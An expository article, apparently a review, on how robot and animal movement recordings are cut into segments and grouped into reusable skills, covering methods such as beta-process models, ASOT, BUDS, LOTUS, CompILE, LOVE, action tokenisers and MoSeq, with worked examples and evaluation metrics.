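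With an ordinary hidden Markov model, a person must also choose the number of labels. Fox and colleagues avoid this with a beta process, which works like an endless row of biased coins, one per possible behaviour. The model flips every coin for each recording, and the heads are the behaviours that the recording may contain. The chances of heads add up to a finite number, so each recording gets only a few. Some coins come up heads often, so recordings tend to share behaviours. The fitting algorithm repeatedly tries adding or removing behaviours and accepts or rejects each change based on how probable the result is.

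The number of skills then comes from the data, but people's assumptions still affect it. Niekum and colleagues used this model to cut robot demonstrations into segments, with settings taken from Fox's work on human exercise. For simulated demonstrations, they had to change the settings for the movement rules because the data had very different statistics.

Niekum and colleagues' simulated demonstrations showed a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, stacking a red block on a green one in five layouts. The software matched most of the skills across all five, although one recording got an extra skill. It also gave the same label to picking up the red block and putting it down. In both cases the arm goes down, the gripper opens or closes, and the arm comes up again. Niekum and colleagues then counted the robot as successful in five new layouts, although in one of them the red block fell off because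 part of the green block had been out of the robot's view.

They also guided a physical PR2 through seven demonstrations. In six, the robot picked up a marker and drew an X in a box on a whiteboard. In the other, it lifted the marker above its head. The model gave reaching for the marker and drawing the X the same label, apparently because the hand's position changed in a statistically similar way during both. A separate step told them apart by checking which object each segment's endpoint was near. Although the overhead lift occurred only once, it got its own label in all 50 trial segmentations, so the model doesn't necessarily merge a rare movement with a common one.

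Three of the recordings began with a brief extra skill, a twitch of the shoulder. Niekum and colleagues think the teacher caused it by taking hold of the robot's arm. An auditor who found a "jerk the shoulder" skill would need the original recording to know that it was an accident of how the robot was taught.

The labels can also stand for goals instead of ways of moving. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) kept the beta process but inferred a reward to explain the actions in each segment. In the grid of four rooms, the method found four skills in 5,000 trajectories, and the resulting options ended close to the doorways, much like the hand-written ones. But the trajectories came from an agent that had already learned the grid, so they lacked the hesitation and detours of a human demonstration.

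### Spikes in prediction error

Event segmentation theory, from psychology, holds that people perceive a new event when their predictions start to fail. For example, a person watching someone cook can usually guess the next movement until the cook starts something new. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to cut recordings into segments and tests the method in Minecraft.

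Their method needs a network that predicts a player's next action from what the player has seen so far, without knowing the player's goal. The computer runs it through a recording:

1. At each moment, calculate the loss, −log *P*(action), which is large when the network gave the player's actual action a low probability.
2. Compare the loss with its average since the last boundary.
3. If it exceeds the average by more than a threshold, place a boundary, clear the network's memory and start a new average.

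Deng and colleagues prove that the loss rises at a change of skill under three assumptions: players seldom switch skills, they act predictably within a skill, and the first action after a switch would have been unlikely under the old skill. For example, suppose the chance of a switch is 1%. An action with a probability of 0.8 under the current skill has an overall probability of at least 0.79, so its loss is at most 0.23. After a switch, the player might take an action with a probability of 0.001 under the old skill and 0.9 under the new one. Its probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, so its loss is 4.6. Deng and colleagues set their threshold much higher, at 18, after considering the length and meaning of the segments.

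Real players may not meet the proof's assumptions. If someone in the kitchen always moved the kettle straight after closing the microwave, their actions would be predictable throughout, and the method could put both chores in one segment. A dropped spoon could cause a boundary in the middle of a chore. Deng and colleagues found that the method was unstable in fights, often producing many short segments. It also worked poorly on crafting, because players' mouse movements don't change abruptly when they make an item.

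They therefore let the method also use game logs, which record events such as mining a block. They cut about 1,000 hours of early-game play into 130,000 segments and retrained two existing systems on them. GROOT, which takes a video clip as its instruction, had learned from 128-frame segments. STEVE-1, which can take written instructions, had learned from segments of random length, between 15 and 200 frames.

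Deng and colleagues report average relative improvements of 63.7% for GROOT and 52.1% for STEVE-1 on 12 short tasks. Tasks with low starting scores count heavily in these averages. For example, GROOT's success at finding and chopping wood from open plains rose from 19% to 44%, a relative gain of 131.6%. On the nine GROOT tasks with percentage scores, the average rise was about 17 percentage points, though success at using a torch fell from 97% to 88%. Two larger agents built on these systems showed relative improvements of 11.3% and 20.8% on long tasks. One agent's success at making diamond items rose from 8% to 10%.

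In the STEVE-1 comparison, Deng and colleagues also switched the training data to early-game recordings, which they say suit the test tasks better, so some of the gain may come from the new data rather than from where they cut. STEVE-1 also kept its 200-frame limit. If the 130,000 segments cover all 68 million frames, they average about 520 frames, so the limit must have cut many of them again at arbitrary points.

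A test on GROOT gives better evidence about the cutting itself, because it compares several ways of cutting.

| How the GROOT recordings are cut | Average score over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Fixed length | 64.2 |
| Game events only | 87.4 |
| Prediction error only | 91.8 |
| Both | 93.3 |

Prediction error alone did slightly better than event logs, which most robots don't have. The study's evidence for the boundaries is that prediction error and game events produced similar distributions of segment lengths. This is weak evidence, because two sets of cuts can have the same lengths and fall in different places. The study included no comparison with human judgements.

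### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort. *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (Xu and Gould, 2024) uses it to assign video frames to actions. Its method, ASOT, penalizes rapid label changes, on the assumption that neighbouring frames usually show the same action.

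For a video with *N* frames and *K* possible actions, ASOT fills in a table *T*. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the amount of frame *i* assigned to action *j*, and each frame's entries add up to 1/*N*. The computer looks for the table that minimises:

α *S*(*T*) + (1 − α) *M*(*T*) + λ *D*(*T*) − ε *H*(*T*)

- *M* is the matching cost, Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ. Each frame and each action has an embedding, and *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.
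- *S* is the penalty on rapid label changes, Σ *V*ᵢₖ*L*ⱼₗ*T*ᵢⱼ*T*ₖₗ, summed over every pair of frames *i* and *k* and every pair of actions *j* and *l*. *V*ᵢₖ is 1/*r* if the frames are different but at most *Nr* frames apart, and 0 otherwise. *L*ⱼₗ is 0 if the actions are the same and 1 if they differ. Only nearby frames with different labels add to *S*.
- *D* measures how far the actions' shares of the video are from equal shares, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *b*ⱼ log(*Kb*ⱼ), where *b*ⱼ is action *j*'s share. An action can be missing altogether, but a small λ makes unequal shares cheaper.
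- *H* is the entropy of the table, −Σ *T*ᵢⱼ log *T*ᵢⱼ. Subtracting it favours spreading a frame over several actions, which makes the problem quick to solve.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of smoothness relative to the match with the images. Each frame gets the action with the largest entry for that frame in ASOT's table. To learn the embeddings, the computer starts from rough clusters, then repeatedly uses ASOT's table as temporary labels and trains the network to predict them. During training, it also adds ρ|*i*/*N* − *j*/*K*| to each matching cost, which encourages actions to come in a similar order in every video.

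The smoothness term *S* can remove short actions. Suppose a video has 100 frames and *r* is 0.02, so two frames on each side count as neighbours. If each frame belongs wholly to one action, a single boundary separates three pairs of neighbours. The sum counts each pair twice, so the boundary adds 6 × 50 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03, to *S*. A short action in the middle of a longer one needs two boundaries and adds 0.06. If its correct label fits each of its frames better than the longer action's label by 0.5, the match improves by 0.005 per frame. With α at 0.5, and ignoring *D* and *H*, the short action is kept only if it lasts more than 12 frames.

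Xu and Gould tested ASOT on videos of people cooking and assembling things, not on robots, and gave it the true number of actions. On 50 Salads, which has 50 salad-making videos, it labelled 59.3% of frames correctly with a coarse set of 12 actions. Without the smoothness term in training or testing, accuracy fell to 25.8%. On Breakfast, which has about 1,700 cooking videos, forcing all actions to take equal shares of the frames cut accuracy from 56.1% to 29.7%.

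Short actions were a problem in these tests too. When Xu and Gould scored the Breakfast videos one at a time, ASOT labelled 63.3% of frames correctly, slightly more than the 62.7% for an older clustering method. But on a measure that gives every action equal weight, ASOT scored 35.9 and the older method scored 42.3. Xu and Gould believe ASOT found the boundaries of long actions well but missed shorter, less common actions. Brushing a burner knob on the way to the kettle takes a fraction of a second, so smoothing could easily remove it.

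### How bad cuts appear in a recording

Flickering labels are easy to see in a plot of the labels over time, where one smooth reach appears as a row of thin stripes, often alternating between the same two labels. Overall accuracy can hide this flicker. When Xu and Gould applied ASOT's smoothing to the output of a network trained on human labels, frame accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 78.3%, but a score for finding whole segments doubled, from 34.9 to 69.9. The original labels were mostly right frame by frame but gave a poor list of segments. A person can fix flicker with a larger penalty or a stronger preference for keeping the same label, but then has to check which short movements have disappeared.

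A boundary at a pause may not mark the end of a chore, because people also pause to think or to get a better grip on the controls. Such boundaries often look convincing because people do pause between chores. A plot of the arm's speed shows whether the boundaries fall wherever the arm stops. Niekum and colleagues removed the pauses between movements in their simulated demonstrations because the pauses would have given the segmentation method an unfair advantage. An auditor can also remove the pauses and see which boundaries remain.

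Lighting causes a similar problem for methods that use images. If a lamp comes on while the arm is moving the kettle, the image embedding may jump and cause the method to split the movement in two, even though the joint angles show nothing unusual. Changing the brightness of the images and cutting the recording again should move or remove a boundary caused by the light.

Overlapping actions are harder to spot, because the labels can look clean. Fox and colleagues' model assigns each moment to exactly one behaviour. ASOT can divide a frame between two actions, but choosing the largest entry discards the smaller one. If a person holds a cabinet open with one robot arm and lifts the kettle with the other, the whole segment may be labelled "lift the kettle", or it may get a separate label from ordinary kettle-lifting even though it contains no new action. An auditor can look for objects that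 move during a segment but don't appear in its name, such as a cabinet door that swings during "lift the kettle".

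## Grouping segments into a small reusable set

Cutting the 400 kitchen recordings into individual chores would give about 1,600 segments, most of them showing the same few chores done slightly differently. Grouping them requires deciding which differences to ignore. A kettle that starts ten centimetres further left probably doesn't require a new skill. A harder case is an arm movement that reaches for a drawer in one recording and pushes a tray into an oven in another. An engineer who wants to reuse the movement would count one skill, but an auditor listing what the robot can do would count two.

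### Clustering segments after the cutting

Zhu, Stone and Zhu (2021), in *Bottom-Up Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, treated grouping as a separate step. Their method, BUDS, learns from recordings of people steering an arm through long tasks:

1. A network turns the camera images and joint readings at each moment into one embedding.
2. The computer chops each recording into ten-step pieces and keeps joining the two neighbouring pieces whose average embeddings are closest. The joins form a tree, and the segments come from a level of the tree that gives enough pieces without making them too short.
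3. The computer describes each segment by its embeddings at the start, middle and end, then clusters the segments from all the recordings together.
4. Each cluster becomes the training data for one policy.

Using the start, middle and end preserves the direction of a movement. Opening a drawer and closing it have nearly the same average, but their endpoints are swapped.

BUDS scores the similarity of each pair of segments as exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between their descriptions and σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 1, two segments a distance of 1 apart score 0.61, and two segments 3 apart score 0.01. Spectral clustering then groups the segments so that scores tend to be high within groups and low between them.

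The scores don't determine how many groups to make. Zhu and colleagues tried five different numbers of groups on a simulated cooking task, using 100 recordings. In the task, the arm turns on a stove, cooks an ingredient in a pot, serves the dish and turns the stove off.

| Number of skills | Success on the cooking task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 24.2% |
| 6 | 72.0% |
| 9 | 60.6% |
| 11 | 44.6% |

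Each policy has to handle too many different situations if there are too few skills, and has too little data if there are too many. Six skills therefore suited 100 recordings and this network, and more recordings might well have supported more. Zhu and colleagues chose six because it did best on this task, so the 72.0% is probably a little too high.

The choice of sensors also made a large difference. Success fell to 41.4% when the embeddings used only images and to 36.8% when they used only joint readings. With only the fixed camera, which couldn't see objects hidden behind others, it was 7.4%. When a changepoint method produced the segments and the rest of the system stayed the same, success was 23.4%.

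Zhu and colleagues found that the clusters from a physical robot matched recognisable subtasks, but they added the names afterwards, as their own interpretations. Each policy also takes a subgoal as input, a vector that specifies what to reach next. An auditor with six named BUDS skills therefore has six policies, each of which a controller can direct toward many different subgoals.

Segments can also be grouped by when they happen. *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury, 2019) starts by dividing every recording into the same number of equal parts, then trains a network to predict which part a state belongs to. It corrects the predictions so that the parts stay in order, and repeats both steps. This suits a maze, where everyone passes the same places in the same sequence. It would work badly for kitchen chores done in any order. People also still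 have to choose the number of parts.

### A library that keeps growing

BUDS needs all its recordings at the start. *LOTUS* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends BUDS to a robot that learns new tasks over time, and replaces the embeddings with ones from DINOv2, a vision network trained on a huge collection of images.

LOTUS chooses its initial number of skills with the silhouette score. For one segment, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is:

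*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A segment with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 0.75 and fits its group well. One with *a* = 5 and *b* = 4 scores −0.2 and would fit better in the neighboring group. The computer tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number with the highest score.

When a new task arrives, the computer scores each new segment against the existing groups. If the best score is above a threshold, the segment joins that group and the robot retrains the skill with it. Otherwise, the segment starts a new skill. In preliminary tests, a range of thresholds worked.

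On one set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded on newly learned tasks 61% of the time. Forbidding new skills lowered this rate by 13 percentage points. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, brought it down to 12% on the same recordings. A similar network without skills needed 25 demonstrations per new task to match the overall score LOTUS reached with ten.

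An audit goes out of date as the skill library grows. Skills that an auditor has already tested change as new segments join them, and old tasks can start using new skills. Wan and colleagues taught a physical robot to put bread on an oven tray, and later to put a bowl on it. The robot then used a skill learned from the bowl task in the bread task. They count this reuse as a success, but an auditor would have to test the bread task again.

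### Learning boundaries and skill codes together

A method that divides recordings into segments before grouping them can't use the groups to improve the boundaries. *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) learns both steps together. One network reads a recording, predicts where the first segment ends, and summarises that segment as a skill code *z*. It then hides the segment and repeats this on the rest. A policy π(*a* | *s*, *z*) has to reproduce the recorded actions from the codes. Training adjusts both networks together, so boundaries that make the actions hard to reproduce tend to move.

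People set the number of segments, and results got slightly worse when that number was wrong. They also set an expected segment length, which discourages one-step segments and segments that cover the whole recording.

Kipf and colleagues tested CompILE on a simulated two-jointed arm that touched three coloured balls in a given order. CompILE recovered the exact boundaries 62.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for a baseline that cut wherever the next action was surprising, an idea Deng and colleagues later used in Minecraft. When Kipf and colleagues supplied the correct skill codes during training, CompILE's result rose to 99.5%, so most of the difficulty was in working out which segments belonged together. For sequences of five balls, CompILE recovered the exact boundaries 41.7% of the time without the codes.

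CompILE's tests used numbered codes. Shankar and Gupta (2020), in *Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference*, used continuous ones, so that nobody has to choose the number of skills. They trained three networks. The first, *q*, reads a whole recording τ and guesses ζ, the sequence of skill codes and stopping points behind it. The second, π, chooses actions. The third, η, chooses skills using only what has happened so far, which is all a robot has when it runs. Leaving out terms that training can't change, the networks maximise:

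*J* = E[Σ log π(*a*ₜ | past, ζ) + Σ log η(ζₜ | past) − log *q*(ζ | τ)]

The first sum rewards codes that explain the recorded actions, and the second rewards codes that η could have predicted. The last term rewards *q* for spreading probability over many codes unless the evidence favours particular ones. Shankar and Gupta say this also stops *q* from giving every recording the same code.

Nearby codes tend to produce similar movements, so a robot can substitute one for another. But the skills have no natural boundaries, so an auditor's count depends on how finely they sample the codes.

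### Compression as the test of a skill

One way to choose between sets of skills is to compare how well they compress the data. Under the minimum description length principle, the best set gives the shortest total description, counting both the skill definitions and the data described with them. A skill is worth including if defining it once and referring to it later is shorter than writing out the movement each time.

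Suppose cutting and clustering turn three recordings into the sequences ABCD, ABE and CDAB. A stands for reaching for the kettle, B for lifting it, C for gripping the cabinet door, D for pulling it open and E for pouring.

| | Written out | With R1 = AB and R2 = CD |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | ABCD, ABE, CDAB | R1 R2, R1 E, R2 R1 |
| Symbols in the recordings | 11 | 6 |
| Symbols in the rules | 0 | 4 |
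| Total | 11 | 10 |

The rules save one symbol in total, which comes from R1. A rule that covers *L* symbols and occurs *n* times saves (*n* − 1)(*L* − 1) − 1 symbols. This is 1 for AB, which occurs three times, and 0 for CD, which occurs twice. The description length is therefore the same whether or not opening the cabinet counts as a skill.

Now suppose the person hesitated in the second recording and the cutting method made the pause a separate segment, turning ABE into AXBE. Written out in full, the recordings have 12 symbols. With the rules, they become R1 R2, A X B E and R2 R1, which is 8 symbols plus 4 in the rules, also 12, so one bad cut has removed the gain. If AB had occurred 50 times, the same mistake would have reduced its saving only from 48 symbols to 47. Cutting errors are therefore most likely to make the method miss rare skills.

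Sequitur, an older algorithm for text, finds rules like these as it reads. It replaces any pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs twice with a rule, and deletes any rule that it uses only once. It would create R2 even though R2 saves nothing. Its rules can contain other rules, and Harvey and colleagues use this to build a hierarchy of skills in Minecraft.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, built the same principle into a neural network. They point out that training a model only to reproduce recordings leaves the choice of skills open, because one skill per action and one skill per recording can both reproduce the data perfectly. Their method, LOVE, therefore looks for the shortest code that still reproduces the recordings well enough. The code length is:

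*L* = *n* × *H*

Here *n* is the average number of skills in a recording, and *H* is the entropy of the skills, the average information needed to specify which one comes next. For example, suppose each recording shows an agent picking up three objects from ten equally likely kinds. With one skill per kind of object, *L* is 3 × ln 10, or 6.9. If each action is its own skill instead, and a recording has 30 steps with five equally likely actions, *L* is 30 × ln 5, or 48.3.

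With one skill per recording, the message length depends on the number of recordings. For 2,000 different recordings, it is ln 2,000, or 7.6, which is worse than 6.9. For 500, it is 6.2, which is better, even though the robot would need 500 separate skills, because LOVE counts the length of the message but not the length of the skill definitions. In practice, a small limit on the number of skills prevents the robot from learning one per recording. Jiang and colleagues leave measuring the definitions to future work.

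LOVE was tested on 2,000 recordings from a grid world in which an agent walked to three objects and picked each one up. Its F1 score for finding the boundaries between pickups was 0.92, and F1 is high only if a method finds most of the real boundaries and places few false ones. Two methods without the compression term scored 0.32, because their skills lasted a single action. Forcing those skills to last at least three steps raised the scores only to 0.35 and 0.36. Agents then used the skills to learn longer tasks with five objects and no reward until the end, and only the agent with LOVE's skills succeeded.

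These tidy recordings came from a program that always took the shortest path. Jiang and colleagues warn that on messier data, LOVE might learn skills from noise or unhelpful habits. They also saw a rare failure in which LOVE's code was shorter than the best faithful description of the data, because LOVE had reproduced the data imperfectly. An auditor might need the details it leaves out.

How well a problem's solutions compress can also help indicate whether skills are worth learning. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) proves, under mild approximations, that LOVE's objective matches a measure of how poorly those solutions compress. On a small grid world where the measure was 0.15, an agent with LOVE's skills needed 0.02% as much practice as it did without them. On a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, where the measure was 0.81, it needed 73% as much.

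*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) adds a similar penalty, caps the number of skills and keeps only those used often enough. LOVE also drops rarely used skills. If one network runs every skill, removing a code from those the controller can choose doesn't remove the behaviour from the network, so an auditor should ask for the dropped codes as well.

### From codebooks to skill tokens

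A language model reads text as tokens, which are common strings of characters. To find units like these in robot recordings, a computer first has to turn continuous movements into symbols. Vector quantisation does this with a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. The computer replaces each new vector with the nearest entry and records that entry's number.

*PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives each time step a code this way, based on both the action and what the robot saw. Training favours codes that help predict the next observation and recover the original action. PRISE then applies byte-pair encoding, which merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring codes into a new token and repeats until it has the chosen number of tokens.

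In the three kitchen recordings, the first merge would be AB and the second CD. After that, every remaining pair occurs only once, so with a larger vocabulary the algorithm would start merging whole recordings into single tokens. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem with large vocabularies, whose long tokens may fit the training recordings but never be useful again. If the vocabulary is too small, tokens last barely longer than single actions.

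A PRISE token is a short skill. Once the controller picks a token, the robot runs its codes in a fixed order, and a decoder turns each code into an action that suits the current camera view. If the kettle slips out of the gripper halfway through, the robot still runs the remaining codes, and longer tokens lead to larger errors. Zheng and colleagues therefore cap how long a skill can run when they adapt it to a new task.

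### Action tokens since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have used the same compression tools for a different purpose in vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Many of these models produce actions one token at a time, as a language model produces text. A simple scheme gives every action value its own token, so five time steps with seven values each take 35 tokens. Long sequences make the models slow, and near-identical neighbouring tokens make them hard to train well. *TokenPB* (2026) notes that a model can often score well on such data just by copying the previous token.

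*FAST* (2025) compresses a short run of actions, called a chunk, before the model learns from it:

1. It rescales the action values to a standard range.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each joint, describing the movement as a mixture of slow and fast waves.
3. It rounds the wave strengths to whole numbers.
4. It lists the slow waves of all the joints first, then the faster ones, and compresses the list with byte-pair encoding.

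Suppose one joint's commands, after scaling, are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The transform gives wave strengths of about 3.0, −2.2, 0 and −0.2, which round to 3, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the transform gives 0.2, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8, which differ from the original commands only because of the rounding. Two non-zero numbers therefore describe this smooth movement fairly well.

Later tokenisers learn more of this process from data. *FASTer* (2025) uses several codebooks in sequence, each encoding what the previous one missed. If the first has entries 0, 5 and 10, it encodes 7.3 as 5, leaving 2.3. A second codebook with entries −2, 0 and 2 then adds 2, giving 7. *FASTer* measures how accurately the codes reproduce actions for a given code length, and reports tests on four physical robots and four simulated environments.

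*ActionPiece* (September 2026) describes several other designs. OAT orders its tokens from coarse to fine, and X-Tokenizer uses a vision-language model as a teacher so that its tokens carry some meaning from the scene. *ActionPiece* trains tokens to preserve the physical ordering of movements and measures how well neighbouring tokens stay neighbours after decoding. X-Tokenizer seems the most likely of the three to produce tokens that a person could name, but none of their goals requires nameable tokens.

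A skill is something a robot can start, carry out and finish. An action token helps encode motor commands, and it can compress them very well without corresponding to a skill. A FAST token might contain the lowest-frequency components of three joints' motion across a whole action chunk, with no start or end of its own. The same token could appear when the arm lifts a kettle and when it lifts a knife. A list of every token would be more like an alphabet than an inventory of skills, and banning a token wouldn't reliably ban a behaviour.

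Some models don't have a discrete set of action tokens. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) contrasts token-based models with diffusion and flow models, which start from random noise and directly produce a whole chunk of continuous actions.

### Splitting one skill and merging two

Kipf and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in their grid world. The agent's instructions named types of object, such as which type to pick up, but CompILE's codes mostly stood for locations. Picking up the same type of object therefore used different codes depending on where it was, and objects of different types could share a code if they were in the same place. The codes were still useful for learning new tasks, and nothing in CompILE's training favored grouping by object over grouping by location. Moving a camera could cause similar splits if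 it changed the embeddings more than changing the chore did.

In an audit, splitting makes a behaviour look rarer than it is. Suppose turning on a burner accounts for 6% of the segments, and the method spreads it evenly over three codes. Each code then has 2% of the segments, and a rule that drops codes below 3% would remove all three from the inventory. Splitting also makes restrictions unreliable, because an operator who disables the skill for the left burners may leave the skill for the right burners working. An auditor who tests one copy learns little about the others, since each is trained on different examples.

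Merging is harder to notice. In Wan and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, the skill for reaching the bottom drawer also pushed an oven tray inside. They attribute this to the similar motion and present it as useful transfer, which it is. But an auditor who saw the skill in the drawer task would probably name it "reach for the drawer", and someone reading that name wouldn't expect the skill to push things into an oven. Niekum and colleagues' PR2 robot had a similar problem when reaching for a marker and drawing with it received the same label.

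Watching a few examples may not reveal the second purpose. If 5% of a skill's segments push a tray, an auditor who watches ten at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them. Watching 59 raises that chance to about 95%. Splits are easier to find because an auditor can look for pairs of codes that do the same thing.

Making the conditions part of the skill is one way to prevent bad merges. *SkillZip* (2026) does this for written instructions that software agents follow. It doesn't merge instructions that apply under incompatible conditions, even if they look identical, or delete an instruction just because it occurs only once. A robot version would need recordings of the relevant conditions, such as whether the oven is on, but the 30 numbers in the kitchen recordings don't include what is inside the kettle.

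People can also make merging less likely by asking for more clusters, at the price of more splitting and less data for each skill.

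## Checking the segments, with lessons from animal and surgical movement

To find out whether a method has split or merged behaviours, researchers have to compare its segments with something the method didn't use, usually labels that people made while watching the recordings. The same segments can score well or badly in this comparison, depending on how researchers calculate the score.

### Three ways to score the same labels

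Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The first 80 show walking, the next 10 grasping and the last 10 placing. A method labels all 100 frames "walking".

Frame accuracy is the fraction of frames labelled correctly, so this method scores 80% even though it missed both moments when the robot handled an object.

Mean intersection over union gives every behaviour equal weight. Each behaviour's score is the number of frames that both the method and the person gave that label, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. Walking scores 80/100, or 0.8. Grasping and placing each score 0/10. The mean is 0.8/3, or 26.7%.

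Segment F1 at 50% overlap counts whole segments. A segment is correct if its intersection over union with a real segment of the same behaviour is above 0.5, and each real segment can count only once. Precision is the share of the method's segments that are correct, and recall is the share of real segments that it found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

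The method's single segment overlaps the real walk by 80%, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. If the robot had walked for 40 frames, grasped, walked for another 40 and then placed the object, the single segment would overlap each walk by only 40%. F1 would be 0, while frame accuracy would still be 80%.

Now suppose another method labels the original recording correctly, except that it calls every tenth walking frame "grasping".

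| Labels | Frame accuracy | Mean intersection over union | Segment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything "walking" | 80% | 26.7% | 50% |
| Correct, but with flicker | 92% | 81.9% | 20% |

The flicker breaks the walk into eight pieces that are each too short to count, and only F1 shows the damage.

Real recordings can be far more lopsided than this one. Ding, Sener and Yao (2022) found in *Temporal Action Segmentation* that, in the Breakfast cooking videos, frying a pancake takes up 639 times as many frames as taking butter. A method could miss every instance of taking butter and lose almost no frame accuracy.

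Papers also define F1 differently, and scores computed under different rules can't be compared. Harvey and colleagues use the 50% overlap rule, but point out that CompILE's F1 requires each boundary to be within one time step of the real one. *Unsupervised learning of action classes with continuous temporal embedding* (2019) draws 15 random frames from a segment and counts the segment as correct if at least half of them match.

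### Matching skill codes to human labels

Discovered skills have numbers instead of names, so researchers must decide which human label "skill 3" stands for before they can mark it right or wrong. They usually do this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of skills and labels that gives the most matching frames. If there are more skills than labels, the leftover skills count as background. A method that splits one behaviour between two skills therefore gets credit for only one of them.

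The algorithm can make a new pairing for each recording or one pairing for the whole dataset. Suppose two kitchen recordings each have 50 frames of opening the microwave and 50 of moving the kettle. A method uses code 1 for the microwave and code 2 for the kettle in the first recording, then swaps the codes in the second. The method's frame accuracy is 100% with a new pairing for each recording and 50% with one pairing for the whole dataset.

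Only the single pairing tests whether the skills are reusable. A policy trained on every code 1 segment would learn from equal numbers of microwave and kettle examples, and the 100% score hides this bad merge. *Joint Visual-Temporal Embedding for Unsupervised Learning of Actions in Untrimmed Sequences* (2020) notes that pairing video by video usually gives higher accuracy but lets a cluster change its label from one video to the next.

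The difference can be large. *TAEC* (2023) reports results for one method on instructional YouTube videos under both rules:

| Score | New pairing for each video | One pairing for all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | 67.9% | 46.6% |
| Mean intersection over union | 23.7% | 10.7% |
| Segment F1 | 49.4% | 29.5% |

A simpler baseline reached a frame accuracy of 62.2% with a new pairing for each video. Comparing this with the 46.6% would make the baseline look better, although it was less accurate under either rule. In Harvey and colleagues' Minecraft test with 44 labels, moving to a single pairing cut F1 from 55% to 18%.

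A single pairing may cover only one activity. Ding and colleagues found that most unsupervised methods work on videos of one activity at a time and make a separate pairing for each. This doesn't penalise a method for using one code for pouring while making coffee and another for pouring while making tea. *Temporal Action Segmentation with High-level Complex Activity Labels* (2021) describes pairing across all activities at once as the most challenging case, and it is the case that matters for a robot that should reuse a grasp in a new chore.

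### MoSeq and mouse "syllables"

Behavioural segmentation describes recorded animal or human movement by dividing it into units. Biologists use it to study, for example, how a drug or mutation changes a mouse's behaviour. They have done more than roboticists to check their units against evidence other than human labels.

Motion Sequencing, or MoSeq, divides a mouse's movement into short units called syllables, such as a turn, a pause or a rear (standing up on the hind legs). It uses video from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point. Software finds the mouse, rotates every image so that the animal faces the same way, and reduces each image to a few numbers. An autoregressive hidden Markov model, from the same family that Fox and colleagues applied to people exercising, then labels every frame with a syllable. A "stickiness" setting controls how readily the label changes.

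*Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area important for choosing actions, encodes these syllables. Researchers could also reinforce a single syllable by stimulating dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, in response to what the mouse was doing. This suggests that at least some syllables are units the mouse's brain uses, though it doesn't prove that every boundary is in the right place.

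Depth cameras are hard to set up and have trouble with reflections, and most laboratories instead use ordinary video and track keypoints, which are spots on the body such as the nose and the base of the tail. When Weinreb and colleagues ran MoSeq on eight keypoints per mouse, it produced implausibly short syllables because of jitter, the slight jumps from frame to frame in the tracking software's estimate of each keypoint, even when the mouse is still. When several cameras filmed the same body part, its overall path matched across cameras but the jitter didn't, so the jitter couldn't be real movement. Smoothing the data removed the jitter but also blurred the real transitions.

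Keypoint-MoSeq models the noise and the behaviour together. The current syllable determines how the pose changes. The pose, together with the animal's position and heading, determines where the keypoints should be, and each keypoint has its own noise level. If the tail keypoint jumps sideways for one frame while the rest of the body moves smoothly, the model can treat the jump as a tracking error. On six hours of video of six mice, keypoint-MoSeq found 25 syllables that people could easily tell apart.

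### Clustering methods and the comparison with keypoint-MoSeq

*B-SOiD, an open-source unsupervised algorithm for identification and fast prediction of behaviors* (Hsu and Yttri, 2021) introduced a different approach. As *Open-source tools for behavioral video analysis* describes it, B-SOiD turns the keypoints into features of pose and movement, then maps the frames so that similar ones lie close together. It looks for dense clusters on this map and trains a classifier to recognise them in new recordings. It takes time into account only through the features, which cover about a tenth of a second.

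Weinreb and colleagues ran keypoint-MoSeq, B-SOiD and two other methods on the same recordings. The median unit lasted about 400 milliseconds with keypoint-MoSeq and between 33 and 100 milliseconds with the others. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because they had set keypoint-MoSeq's stickiness to give that median. Rears are more informative, since a depth camera shows when the mouse goes up and comes down. Keypoint-MoSeq usually changed label twice per rear, once on the way up and once on the way down, while B-SOiD changed label five to ten times. Both methods' labels predicted the mouse's height about equally well, so B-SOiD had captured what the mouse was doing but not when it started and stopped.

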